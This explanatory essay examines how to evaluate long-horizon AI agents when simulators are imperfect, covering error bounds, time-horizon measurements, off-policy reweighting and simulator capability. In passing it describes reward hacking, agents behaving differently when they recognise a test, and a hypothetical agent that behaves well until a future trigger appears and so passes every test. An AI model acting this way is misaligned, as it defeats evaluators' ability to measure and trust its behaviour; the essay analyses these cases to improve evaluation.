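# Evaluating long-horizon AI agents in simulated environments when the simulator is less capable than the agent

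## Simulated tests of agents and the recursion problem

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions and reading the results over many steps. For example, a language model acts as an agent when it opens a code repository, runs the tests, edits a file and runs the tests again. The agent's environment is everything that responds to its actions, including tools, files, websites, people and the physical world. A rollout is one complete run of an agent in an environment, including every action and response. Evaluators judge agents by collecting and scoring rollouts.

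*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) models the interaction between agent and environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard formalism for a decision-maker that sees only part of its surroundings. At step t, the environment is in a hidden state s_t. The agent picks an action a_t with probability π(a_t | h_t), where π is its policy and h_t is the history of what it has seen and done so far. The environment then moves to a new state with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), and the agent receives an observation o_t with probability O(o_t | s_t, a_t). A simulator is whatever stands in for the real environment in a test. It replaces P and O but leaves π unchanged. Its fidelity is how closely its responses match what the real environment would have returned.

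### Why evaluators simulate

A real trial of a long task takes as long as the task. Testing whether an agent can keep a business solvent for a year takes a year, and the developer will probably have replaced the model before the result comes in. Real trials also cost money and can cause harm, since an agent with access to a real bank account can empty it. Li and colleagues list cost, safety and privacy among the reasons to avoid testing agents in real environments. They add that real environments are not repeatable, so evaluators cannot put a second agent in exactly the situation that the first one faced. This matters because one rollout is weak evidence. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, launches six independent runs of every task when it tests a model, which for a year-long business trial would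 require six businesses.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. But figures from real work are available only after a company has deployed the agent, and they cover only the jobs its staff chose to hand over. An evaluator who wants to know beforehand what an agent would do with a year and a budget has to build a simulation.

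The right simulator depends on whether an evaluator wants to know what the agent *can* do or what it *tends* to do, and a simulator that works for one question may be useless for the other. An artificial setting is often fine for testing ability, because an agent that finds a subtle bug in a made-up repository has still shown that it can find one. The evaluator's job in these tests is to give the agent its best chance, so METR first tries a model on a small development set of tasks and chooses a suitable scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages the loop of actions and responses.

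Measuring an agent's tendencies is different from measuring its ability. How often an agent misleads a customer when sales are poor, for example, depends on how often the simulator puts it in that position and whether it treats the position as real. An agent's recognition that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may change what it does. METR's procedure illustrates the difference between measuring ability and tendencies. Its reviewers search the runs for reward hacks, in which an agent gets the score without doing the task as intended, and decide how to re-score them. These runs distort a measure of ability, but they are the result of interest to someone studying what the agent tends to do.

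Tests of ability also depend on how realistic the simulator is. An agent that persuades a simulated customer to buy something has shown sales skill only if that customer was about as hard to persuade as a real one.

### Four sorts of simulator

Simulators differ most in where their responses come from.

The oldest kind of simulator runs on hand-written rules. A programmer decides in advance what each action will do, for instance with a formula that calculates a product's sales from its price. It is fast and repeatable, and anyone can inspect it. However, its responses reflect the programmer's assumptions about the world, and an action the programmer did not foresee produces an error message or nothing. Li and colleagues also object that hand-built environments take a lot of labour and cover a limited range of situations.

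An executable environment produces its responses by running real code, such as a compiler, a database, or a working copy of a website. If the agent runs a test suite, it sees the suite's actual output. The responses are therefore correct by construction, but only within the environment's scope. For example, an agent in a sealed machine can write an email to a colleague, and the mail program will work correctly, but no colleague will reply.

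Evaluators can also test an agent on recorded data, feeding it a log of past market prices or customer messages to a help desk as if the events were happening now. The data is real, but it records how the world responded to someone else's actions. If the log contains a customer's reply to an apology and the agent offers a refund instead, the log won't show how the customer would have responded to the refund.

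Finally, a language model can simulate the tool, the website or the person. The evaluator gives it a description of the situation and the agent's latest action, and it writes what would come back. Some developers train a model, called a world model, specifically to predict what an environment returns after an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys text-based world models, which produce webpages, terminal outputs, responses from software interfaces and replies from users. The responses depend on the model's training and the evaluator's prompt. Unlike a log or a table of rules, a language model can respond to almost anything, so evaluators use one when a task involves other people.

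These categories overlap. The survey of text world models distinguishes a language model that generates each response itself from one that writes a program, which then runs as the environment. In the second case, the code determines the responses, so a rerun can reproduce them, but the code may not match the website it imitates.

Li and colleagues also map existing text world models by form (free text, structured records, executable code) and by the kind of world they imitate (physical, digital, social, abstract). Executable code has entries under every kind of world except social. This is not very surprising, since there is no source code for how people behave, but it means their map lacks the most dependable form of simulation for settings where an agent has to deal with people.

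### Two senses of horizon

A task's length, or horizon, can mean the number of steps the agent takes or the time a skilled person would need for it. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go what a programmer would write in several attempts. A task that takes a person two hours therefore has no fixed number of steps. Stringing easy jobs together also doesn't make a long task in METR's sense. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

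The number of steps matters directly for a simulator, because it must respond at each one and small errors may build up over a long rollout. The time a human would need is a better indicator of the task's difficulty. A simulated year in a business test measures only time within the scenario, and may take fifty steps or five thousand, depending on how often the agent can act.

The best-known figures for agents' horizons are in human time, and they come from METR. Its staff pay skilled professionals to attempt each task and take the geometric mean of the successful times. They then fit a logistic curve to an agent's successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

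p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where p is the predicted chance of success and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = H the chance is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. It does not follow that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

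In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The same day, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It published a newer reading on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about one human working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures have passed through two news outlets, so they deserve some caution.

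These estimates are less certain than the chart suggests. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 had an estimated human time of eight hours or more. A strong model solves many of those, which leaves few tasks for estimating its upper limit. For example, Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, with a central estimate of 12. Difficulty also rises unevenly with human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that extra human time hardly made a task harder for the AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5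 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR measured its horizons on a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The agent works with real tools in a task environment, not in a language model's simulation, and an automatic check can determine whether it succeeded. So the 16-hour horizon is not evidence that anyone can simulate 16 hours of dealings with other people.

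Correct responses also do not make a test representative of real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's work. Naam finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours at the same success rate on METR's suite. Part of this gap arises because METR's yardstick is human testers with no background in the project, who Naam says were already expected to differ from experts in the field by as much as tenfold. After extrapolating METR's scale to newer models, he estimates the actual gap at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The extrapolation is open to argument, but a large gap is plausible because METR itself calls its tasks much "cleaner" than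 real paid work.

### A firm for a simulated year

Suppose an evaluator tests whether an agent can run a firm by giving it a simulated one for a simulated year. In March the agent cuts its price by a tenth. The simulator then has to produce April's sales figures, which depend on whether the rivals match the cut, how many customers notice, and whether the supplier can fill the larger orders. In May the agent writes to the weaker of two rivals and proposes a merger.

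A hand-written demand formula can roughly model the price cut but not the merger. Executable accounting software will keep the firm's books exactly correct but doesn't model what customers want. Sales records show what buyers did at past prices, in a market where this agent was not competing. Only the language model can write the rival's reply to the letter, and that reply is a guess about what a rival would do.

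The example puts three demands on the simulator:

1. It must answer any action. A capable agent will try things that the evaluator never thought of, and those are often the actions the evaluator most needs to see played out.
2. It must stay consistent with everything it has already returned. If the supplier promised 500 units a month at a fixed price in February, the promise has to hold in October, along with the stock levels, the debts and the rival's memory of the merger letter. Li and colleagues observe that free text only weakly constrains consistency. An evaluator can move the contract and the stock into a database, which helps a great deal, but a supplier's resentment over a late payment is harder to keep in a table.
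3. It must respond as the world would. A fluent and consistent rival who never notices that the agent is undercutting him is still a bad rival, and an agent that beats him has proved little.

The last demand gives rise to the recursion problem. When the environment contains other decision-makers, P in the formalism above includes their policies as well as facts of nature such as the laws of motion. To compute what happens after the price cut, the simulator has to work out how a competent rival would respond, which is the same kind of problem the agent is there to solve. A test of a highly skilled agent may therefore need a similarly skilled simulator, though this is disputed. If it does, the evaluator has to test the simulator's competence before the agent's results mean anything.

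METR's suite largely avoids this difficulty by leaving out other people. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: none involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. A real firm has competitors, limited cash, and mistakes it cannot undo. The November update includes more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that in one of the update's tasks models designed new AI evaluations, and that METR's researchers scored these themselves and found none useful. Human scoring is sensible when no automatic check exists, but it is impractical to have people play every customer and supplier of a simulated firm for a year, several times over.

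The simulator is hard to check for a similar reason. In their survey of agentic environments, Li and colleagues find that methods for checking an environment's correctness are well established, but that there is still little research on its fidelity. The natural way to check fidelity is to compare simulated responses with real ones. For a year of running a firm, the real responses come only from the year-long trial that the evaluator was trying to avoid. Any evidence for simulated tests therefore has to show how good the simulator must be and how anyone could tell whether it is good enough.

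## How simulator errors grow with the length of the task

An error in a simulator can affect everything that comes after it. If a simulated supplier refuses a deal in February that the real one would have accepted, the agent spends the rest of the year running a firm without that deal. The damage depends on the size of the errors and the length of the task, and a short proof shows how the two combine.

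The per-step error, ε, is the total variation distance between the distributions of simulated and real responses to one action. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no possible outcomes. For example, suppose a real supplier who is asked for a discount accepts 70% of the time, haggles 20% and refuses 10%. If the simulated supplier accepts 69% of the time, haggles 21% and refuses 10%, ε is 1%.

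### From one response to a whole rollout

Imagine running the same agent in the real environment and in the simulator side by side, with the random draws arranged so that the two rollouts agree as often as possible. Mathematicians call this a coupling. It works as follows:

1. Both rollouts start in the same situation. The agent has seen the same things in both, so it chooses among actions with the same probabilities, and a shared random draw makes it take the same action.
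2. The real and simulated responses to that action overlap on a share 1 − ε of their probability. For the supplier, the overlap is 69% accepting, 20% haggling and 10% refusing. With probability 1 − ε, both rollouts get the same response, drawn from this overlap. In the remaining 1% of cases the real supplier accepts, the simulated one haggles, and the rollouts part.
3. If the rollouts have not parted, their histories are still identical and the argument repeats. The chance that they are still together after H steps is at least (1 − ε)^H.

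Two rollouts that never part have the same outcome. The success rate in the simulator, p_sim, can therefore differ from the real success rate, p_real, only through the rollouts that do part:

|p_sim − p_real| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

The proof applies even if the environment is complex or has memory, provided that the error bound ε holds after every history the agent can reach and the evaluator scores both rollouts in the same way.

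| Per-step error ε | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With a per-step error of 1%, a 10-step test is still informative. At 100 steps, the guarantee is useless for most purposes, because a simulated success rate of 40% is compatible with any real rate from 0 to 100%. To keep the error in the success rate under 5 percentage points at 1,000 steps, the per-step error has to be about 0.005%, or one wrong response in 20,000.

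It is also hard to show that a simulator is this accurate. Even in a deterministic environment, where each simulated response is either right or wrong, an evaluator would have to check about 60,000 responses without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 20,000. When the real response is random, as with a human supplier, the evaluator needs many real responses to the same action in the same situation, but a real supplier cannot be reset to that situation.

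### Rewards that add up

Many long tests measure a running total, such as a firm's profit, instead of a single success or failure. Suppose each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, and the first reward depends only on the starting situation. The reward at step t (counting from 0) then comes after t simulated responses, so the chance that the rollouts have parted by then is at most tε. In the worst case, parting costs the full reward of 1 at every later step. Adding up the steps from 0 to H − 1 gives a total error of at most

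εH(H − 1)/2.

Doubling the task's length roughly quadruples this limit. At ε = 1% and 100 steps, the limit is 49.5 out of a possible total of 100.

Some analyses discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The same sum then bounds the error by εγ/(1 − γ)², with 1/(1 − γ) taking the place of the horizon. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, the bound is 99, and the largest possible total discounted reward is 100.

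These results are forms of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002; earlier conference version, 1998) for a different purpose. They wanted an algorithm that could explore an unknown environment and determine when its own model of that environment was good enough to plan with. Their lemma limits the error in each transition probability separately. The error in the total return over T steps stays below a target e if every probability is accurate to within the order of (e/(NTG))², where N is the number of states and G is the largest possible return. The required accuracy thus rises only polynomially with T, which was what mattered for their purpose. Unlike the total variation version, this version depends on N, so an evaluator can't use it when the environment consists of free text and N is astronomically large.

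The usual proofs also overstate the error for long tasks. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that they keep charging for new errors at every step, even after the charges add up to more than the whole probability. At ε = 1% and 1,000 steps, the formula above allows an error of 4,995 in a total that cannot exceed 1,000. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the two distributions still overlaps, and find that each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε of the overlap. In the notation used here, their limit for summed rewards is

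H − (1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε,

which comes to about 37 at 100 steps and 900 at 1,000. Their discounted version gives about 50 where the older one gives 99. They also prove that the discounted limit cannot be improved without further assumptions, so a better proof will not rescue long simulations. An evaluator who wants a smaller error has to know something more about the environment.

### Why real errors may be smaller

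These formulas give the worst case. A simulator can do much better if its errors don't affect the quantity the evaluator is measuring. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television playing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static gets almost every observation wrong, so ε is close to 1, but it may still give every strategy its correct value. Similarly, a simulator of a firm can get all of the customers' orders right even if it gets all of their names wrong.

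Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Let v be a function that assigns a value to each state. For a policy π, the Bellman operator combines the expected immediate reward with the discounted value of the next state:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)],

where A is the action that π chooses in state s, and S′ is the state that follows. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets. For a single policy and a single function, many wrong models pass. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the collection of models that pass, and eventually only the true model is left. In a finite environment, this takes no more independent policies than there are actions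 and no more independent functions than there are states.

An evaluator who asks a narrower question can therefore use a cruder simulator. A simulator built to predict a firm's profit may be useless for counting how often the agent misleads customers, because the wording of a customer's complaint hardly affects the profit but may determine whether the agent lies. Noise in the simulator's output is harmless only if the agent ignores it. Language-model agents read everything they are shown, and an agent could infer from odd wording that it is in a test, even if the wording has no commercial meaning.

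The worst case also assumes that once the simulated rollout diverges from the real one, the two never match again. In the example that Lobel and Parr use to show that their limit is tight, the real environment stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. The simulator has some chance at each step of moving from that state to one with no reward, and it never returns. Bankruptcy is permanent in the same way, but many errors in simulating a business fade. If a warehouse restocks to the same level each month, a wrong sales figure in March may make no difference to the stock in May.

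Suppose rollouts diverge with probability ε at each step and, once diverged, return to the same state with probability r at each step. The chance that they are apart at any step never exceeds ε/(ε + r), however long the task is. With ε = 1% and r = 10%, this limit is about 9%, whereas without rejoining the chance climbs towards 100%. But the agent's memory is part of the state. An agent that keeps its whole transcript will still remember March's sales figure after the warehouse has restocked, and may act on it. Rejoining also does little for an evaluator who wants to know whether something, such as a bribe, ever happened during the run, because returning to the same state doesn't undo it.

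### Why the error depends on the agent

So far ε has been a limit on the per-step error in every situation. No evaluator can check a simulator everywhere, so in practice ε is an average over the situations that someone did check. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version of the simulation lemma that averages the total variation distance over the states and actions that a given policy visits inside the simulator. The per-step error therefore depends on the agent as well as the simulator, and it can change with the policy even when the simulator stays the same.

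Suppose an evaluator checks the simulated firm against the records of cautious agents that never changed prices by more than 5%, and finds a per-step error of 0.1%. Over 100 steps, a cautious agent's simulated and real rollouts diverge with probability at most 9.5%. A new agent behaves the same way but also proposes two mergers, and the simulator's error on replies to merger proposals is 50%. The upper bound for this agent is 1 − 0.999^98 × 0.5², or 77%. The original check was accurate for the cautious agents, but it missed this larger error because their records contained no mergers.

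Kearns and Singh designed their algorithm to account for this problem. It treats a state as "known" only after trying every action there many times. Its model includes the known states and replaces all others with a single dummy state that gives no reward. They proved in their Explore or Exploit Lemma that either some policy can achieve close to the best possible return within the known states, or some policy has a substantial chance of reaching an unknown one.

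The same argument shows how an agent's capability affects the error. Scale the return so that it lies between 0 and 1, and suppose that no strategy can earn more than 0.6 on average from the part of the environment that the evaluator has checked. If a new agent earns 0.8 in the real environment, the extra 0.2 must come from runs that leave the checked part. Each of those runs can earn at most 1, so the agent must leave in at least 20% of its runs. *An agent that substantially outperforms everything the evaluator has seen must sometimes go where the evaluator has not looked.*

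Training an agent inside the simulator makes this problem worse. Dann and colleagues warn that a powerful training algorithm will find and exploit small inaccuracies, and that a simulator with 99% average accuracy can still be wrong about one crucial transition that the agent learns to visit repeatedly. An agent that is only tested in the simulator has no chance to learn its flaws through training. However, a developer who keeps whichever model or scaffold scores best in a simulator is also optimising against it, though more weakly.

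To reduce simulator error, Dann and colleagues train the simulator against an adversary that searches for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value. In continuous-control experiments, this reduced prediction error in the strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method needs real data from wherever the adversary goes, so it helps choose which real trials to run but doesn't remove the need for them.

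DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero provides some experimental evidence. It learns a model that predicts rewards and values without reconstructing what the game looks like. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two tasks, pole balancing and lunar landing, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The learned models predicted a policy's value less accurately the more that policy differed from the one that had collected the training data. MuZero still plays well because its search favours actions to which its current policy already assigns high probability, and its model is most accurate for those actions. An evaluator testing a new agent cannot restrict the agent in the same way without changing the result.

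These findings concern how far an agent strays from the checked behaviour, and a more capable agent doesn't always stray further. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on GPT-4o's rollouts to simulate text environments, and a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, often strayed furthest from what the simulators had learned. A weak agent can do things that no competent agent would try. Greater capability therefore raises ε when it leads an agent to new strategies. Whether or not it does, an evaluator has to measure the error again for each new agent.

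### Reweighting old records

An evaluator can avoid simulator error altogether by using records of real rollouts from an older agent. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, corrects for the difference between the two agents. For each recorded rollout, the evaluator divides the new agent's probability of choosing each action by the old agent's, then multiplies these ratios together to get the rollout's weight. The weighted average of the recorded scores estimates the new agent's score. The environment's probabilities cancel because both agents face the same environment, so the evaluator doesn't have to model the supplier.

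The weight is a product with one factor per step. If the new agent is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a 50-step rollout, the weight is 1.2^50, or about 9,100, so this one rollout can outweigh thousands of others.

The typical case is less extreme at 50 steps but still worsens exponentially with task length. Suppose each recorded action is equally likely to have a ratio of 1.2 or 0.8. The average weight is then 1, but the average squared weight over H steps is 1.04^H. At 50 steps this is about 7, so 1,000 records give about as much information as 140 direct runs of the new agent. At 200 steps it is about 2,550, and the 1,000 records give less information than one direct run.

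The variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the horizon, a problem researchers call the curse of horizon. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* cites a lower bound that shows this growth under some additional assumptions. The problem is worse for language models because each action is a string of tokens, and each token contributes a ratio. A 50-step rollout with 100 tokens per action multiplies 5,000 ratios. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes the same problem in training language models, where small shifts in each token's probability can let a few samples dominate an update.

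More careful weighting helps only in some cases. One variant weights each reward using only the actions that came before it, so that later actions don't add noise. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that this does not always reduce the variance in tasks of finite length, but that under some conditions such methods make the variance grow polynomially with task length instead of exponentially.

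Another variant, marginal importance sampling, compares how often the two agents visit each combination of state and action, which avoids multiplying ratios along the whole rollout. This works well when states recur, as on a small grid. For an agent that acts on its entire transcript, the state is the transcript. A transcript almost never recurs, and the ratio of visits is the same long product as before.

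The records also have to contain the relevant actions. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) uses the term "audit blind spots" for situations that the new agent often reaches and the old one rarely did. If the old agent never proposed a merger, the records cannot be used to estimate what a merger is worth without further assumptions, and more records from the same agent would not help. The paper proposes using a limited number of real trials to test the blind spots.

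Importance sampling thus replaces simulator error with variance, and both grow with the length of the task. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) consider importance weights impractical for agents that act over many turns, and train a simulator on the old records instead. Their simulator generates each observation as a whole instead of token by token, which removes one source of accumulating error. They acknowledge that errors can still carry over from one step to the next.

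### What a perfect simulator would prove

Now suppose the simulator is perfect, so that ε = 0. An evaluator runs the agent through n full-length tests, sees no failures, and deploys it once. How likely is it that the agent passes every test and then fails in deployment?

The answer depends on whether the n + 1 runs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probabilities stay the same if someone shuffles their order. This is weaker than independence, since the runs may share some unknown flaw in the agent. If they are exchangeable, a run that fails alone is as likely to be any one of the n + 1 as any other. At most one run can be the only failure, so these n + 1 equal probabilities add up to at most 1. The chance that the deployment alone fails is therefore at most

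1/(n + 1).

With 99 clean tests this is 1%, and getting it down to 0.1% takes 999 tests, each as long as the deployment itself.

This is a limit on how often the whole procedure of testing and then deploying ends in an undetected failure. The chance of failure *given* clean tests can be higher. For example, an agent that fails independently in half of its runs will rarely pass nine tests, but if it does, its next run still has a 50% chance of failing.

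The guarantee also covers only one deployment. For m deployments, the chance that all n tests are clean and at least one deployment fails can be as high as m/(n + m). With 99 tests and 1,000 deployments, that is 91%.

An imperfect simulator adds the coupling error from earlier, so the limit for one deployment becomes 1/(n + 1) + [1 − (1 − ε)^H]. At ε = 0.01% and H = 1,000 steps, the coupling error adds 9.5 percentage points, and running more tests does not reduce it.

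Exchangeability is the difficult assumption here, and perfect simulator responses do not guarantee it. The test scenarios must come from the same distribution as the real ones, but the evaluator has to write them before knowing what the deployment will involve. Developers also tend to fix the failures that tests uncover and then rerun the tests. If they reuse the same scenarios, the final clean runs partly reflect fixes to those particular cases, so the evaluator needs scenarios that played no part in the repairs. Deployment can also change the conditions that the tests imitated. Rivals who have seen the agent's pricing for six months will respond differently, and so will a market in which hundreds of firms use the same agent.

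An agent that behaves differently when it believes it is being tested breaks exchangeability between testing and deployment. To give the agent no clues, a simulator would have to match the world at the time of deployment, including events that have not happened yet. For example, an agent could in principle behave well until it sees proof that someone has solved a famous code-breaking problem that is still open during testing. The evaluator cannot produce the solution, so the agent would pass every test, and even a large number of passes would provide no evidence about what it will do once the solution is published.

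## Whether the simulator must be as capable as the agent

The recursion problem depends on the claim that testing a skilled agent requires a similarly skilled simulator. There are three main positions on this claim.

The strictest view is that a simulator must be as capable as the agent in general. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) gives this view some support. It treats a language model as a simulator of the characters it plays, and argues that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all the characters it can produce. A model that can convincingly play a shrewd supplier, a careful accountant and a ruthless competitor would then need all of their skills. However, this argument ties the simulator's skill to the characters in the environment, not to the agent. If the agent is better at business than any of its suppliers, the simulator still only has to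 be as good as the suppliers.

A more moderate position is that the simulator needs skill only where the environment's response takes skill to produce or depends on facts the simulator lacks. For example, subtracting an order from a warehouse's stock takes no business sense, even if deciding what to order did.

The most optimistic view is that a simulator can rely on rules, running code and records instead of skill. *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of agents in industry, calls a code interpreter or a software interface a "100% high-fidelity simulator" of its own world.

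If a simulator must be as capable as the agent it tests, evaluators will run out of usable simulators as agents improve. Otherwise, evaluators mostly need better engineering.

### Four cases

A short program can track a chess board, reject illegal moves and recognise checkmate without being able to play. That is enough to test whether an agent knows the rules. To measure how well the agent plays, the simulator must also supply an opponent that isn't much weaker than the agent. Under the Elo rating system, a player's expected score against an opponent rated d points lower is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). An agent 800 points above its opponent scores 99%, and one 1,200 points above scores 99.9%, so an evaluator would need roughly a thousand games with each agent to tell them apart reliably.

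The opponent's skill can be very narrow, though. A chess engine can beat every human player but can't write an email. Chess counts against the strict position because the simulator has to match the agent only at chess. The evaluator can also have the agent play a copy of itself, which is always equally strong. But neither opponent would show how the agent fares against a human club player, who makes different mistakes.

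A software repository is the best case for replacing skill in the simulator, because running the code gives the correct output even if the agent's fix is too subtle for most programmers to follow. The same machine can test a weak agent or a superhuman one, at least until the task involves other people. The survey's "100%" is too high for some digital environments. Ding and Wang (2026) point out in *Grounded Scaling* that web pages change between runs and software interfaces vary in what they return, so a frozen copy of a website is exact only for the moment it was copied.

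Suppose an agent proposes a laboratory experiment that nobody has tried, such as testing a new compound on an enzyme. A simulator as capable as the agent is not enough here, because it does not have the result either, and the result is a fact about the world that skill alone does not supply. Physical simulation helps to some extent, but *Empowering Real-World* notes that even the most advanced robot simulators do not fully model air resistance, friction, lighting and sensor noise. Ding and Wang argue that progress on such tasks is limited by the speed of physical verification, which more computing power does not increase.

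An evaluator can still test parts of the agent's laboratory work. For example, the evaluator can have the simulated lab return a contaminated reading and check whether the agent notices. A laboratory's unpublished results can also supply real outcomes when the agent proposes an experiment the laboratory has already run, though an inventive agent will often propose experiments that aren't in the records.

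In a simulated market, how capable the simulator must be depends on who reacts to the agent. If the agent sells to thousands of small buyers, a demand formula fitted to past sales may be good enough, because no single buyer's cleverness matters much. If it has one large competitor, the simulator needs about as much strategic skill as that competitor to reproduce its response to a price cut. When an excellent agent competes with ordinary firms, the simulator has to imitate ordinary managers, including their mistakes. That gets harder if the agent makes an offer unlike any those managers have received, since their past behaviour is then a poor guide. If the competitors use AI agents of the same generation, the simulator has to match the agent, at least in business strategy.

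The moderate position fits these cases best. It implies that evaluators can't judge a simulator by its general capability, because the skill and the facts it needs vary from one response to the next.

### Skill at acting and skill at simulating

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof recovers this model from the agent's choices under different goals. It assumes that the agent sees the environment's full state, an assumption that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes. According to the later paper, the error in the original theorem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agent can achieve, a measure of how much planning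 they take. Halving the error therefore requires goals four times as deep.

The theorem shows that a capable agent must contain a good model of its environment, but the converse doesn't hold. A flight simulator, for example, can predict how an aircraft responds to the controls without being able to plan a journey. So the theorem doesn't support the strict position. It also doesn't guarantee that a capable agent will simulate well when asked to.

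Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *OccuBench* that strong agents are not necessarily strong simulators. They built 382 tasks from professional work, such as hospital triage and customs processing, in which a language model generates the responses of the workplace software. They ran eight agents with three different models as the simulator. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the best agent, completing 79.6% of tasks with the default simulator, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. But when GPT-5.2 was the simulator, the eight agents completed only 29.3% of tasks on average, compared with 67.9% under Gemini 3 Flash and 63.4% under Qwen 3.5 Plus.

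It is less clear that GPT-5.2's responses were unrealistic. The pipeline that produced the tasks had used Gemini 3 Flash to check that they were solvable, which gave that model an advantage, though Qwen 3.5 Plus did well without it. Hu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the GPT-5.2 simulator made an agent fail, but none clearly shows an unrealistic response. In one, the agent had to authorise the return of a product delivered in November 2023 with a 30-day return window. GPT-5.2 compared the dates and refused. A real shop might well have refused too, but the task required the return to go through. In another, GPT-5.2 added two empty rooms to an emergency department, and the agent put a patient in one of them, although its instructions were to use the room another patient had just left. In the third, GPT-5.2 left a tier 2 specialist off a staff list, but according to the published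 trace the agent had asked only for staff of tier 3 or above.

As a simulator, GPT-5.2 clearly departed from what the tasks required, but nobody compared any of the simulators with a real hospital or shop. The experiment therefore shows that a good agent can be a poor simulator for scripted tests, but not that it understands the world less well.

The other two simulators ranked 24 of the 28 pairs of agents in the same order, and both ranked GPT-5.2 first. As an agent, Qwen 3.5 Plus had a task completion rate about ten percentage points lower than GPT-5.2's, so a weaker model can simulate tools for a stronger one well enough to produce a plausible ranking. However, the tasks were short, averaging 16 tool calls.

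Training a model specifically to simulate can also make up for a lack of general capability. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents a simulator of human users with only 9 billion parameters, small by current standards. It scored 65.7 on an index of 23 datasets covering conversation, role play and related skills. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a much more general model, scored 64.9. The paper warns that a simulator can match people's style without matching how they reveal information over a conversation or how difficult they make the agent's task.

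A simulator cannot supply real facts it was not given, however capable or well trained it is. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators model a field's logic and not its data. For example, a simulated drug-interaction check returns contraindications, but the model makes up the values. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a world model for language-model agents, finds that fidelity drops without enough detail about the starting situation. It also finds that agents trained in consistent but fictional worlds improve at real search tasks. Made-up facts may therefore be fine for training an agent, but an evaluator who wants to predict its results at a particular hospital needs that hospital's facts.

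### The entanglement conjecture

In *Entanglement*, Vojtěch Kovařík of the Czech Technical University in Prague and his co-authors conjecture that an AI system needs a lot of information about its environment to solve any important task. They think this need may make realistic tests of important tasks prohibitively expensive. They call the information that a particular system receives while doing a task its actual entanglement. The minimum entanglement is the least information that any system would need to do the task to a given standard.

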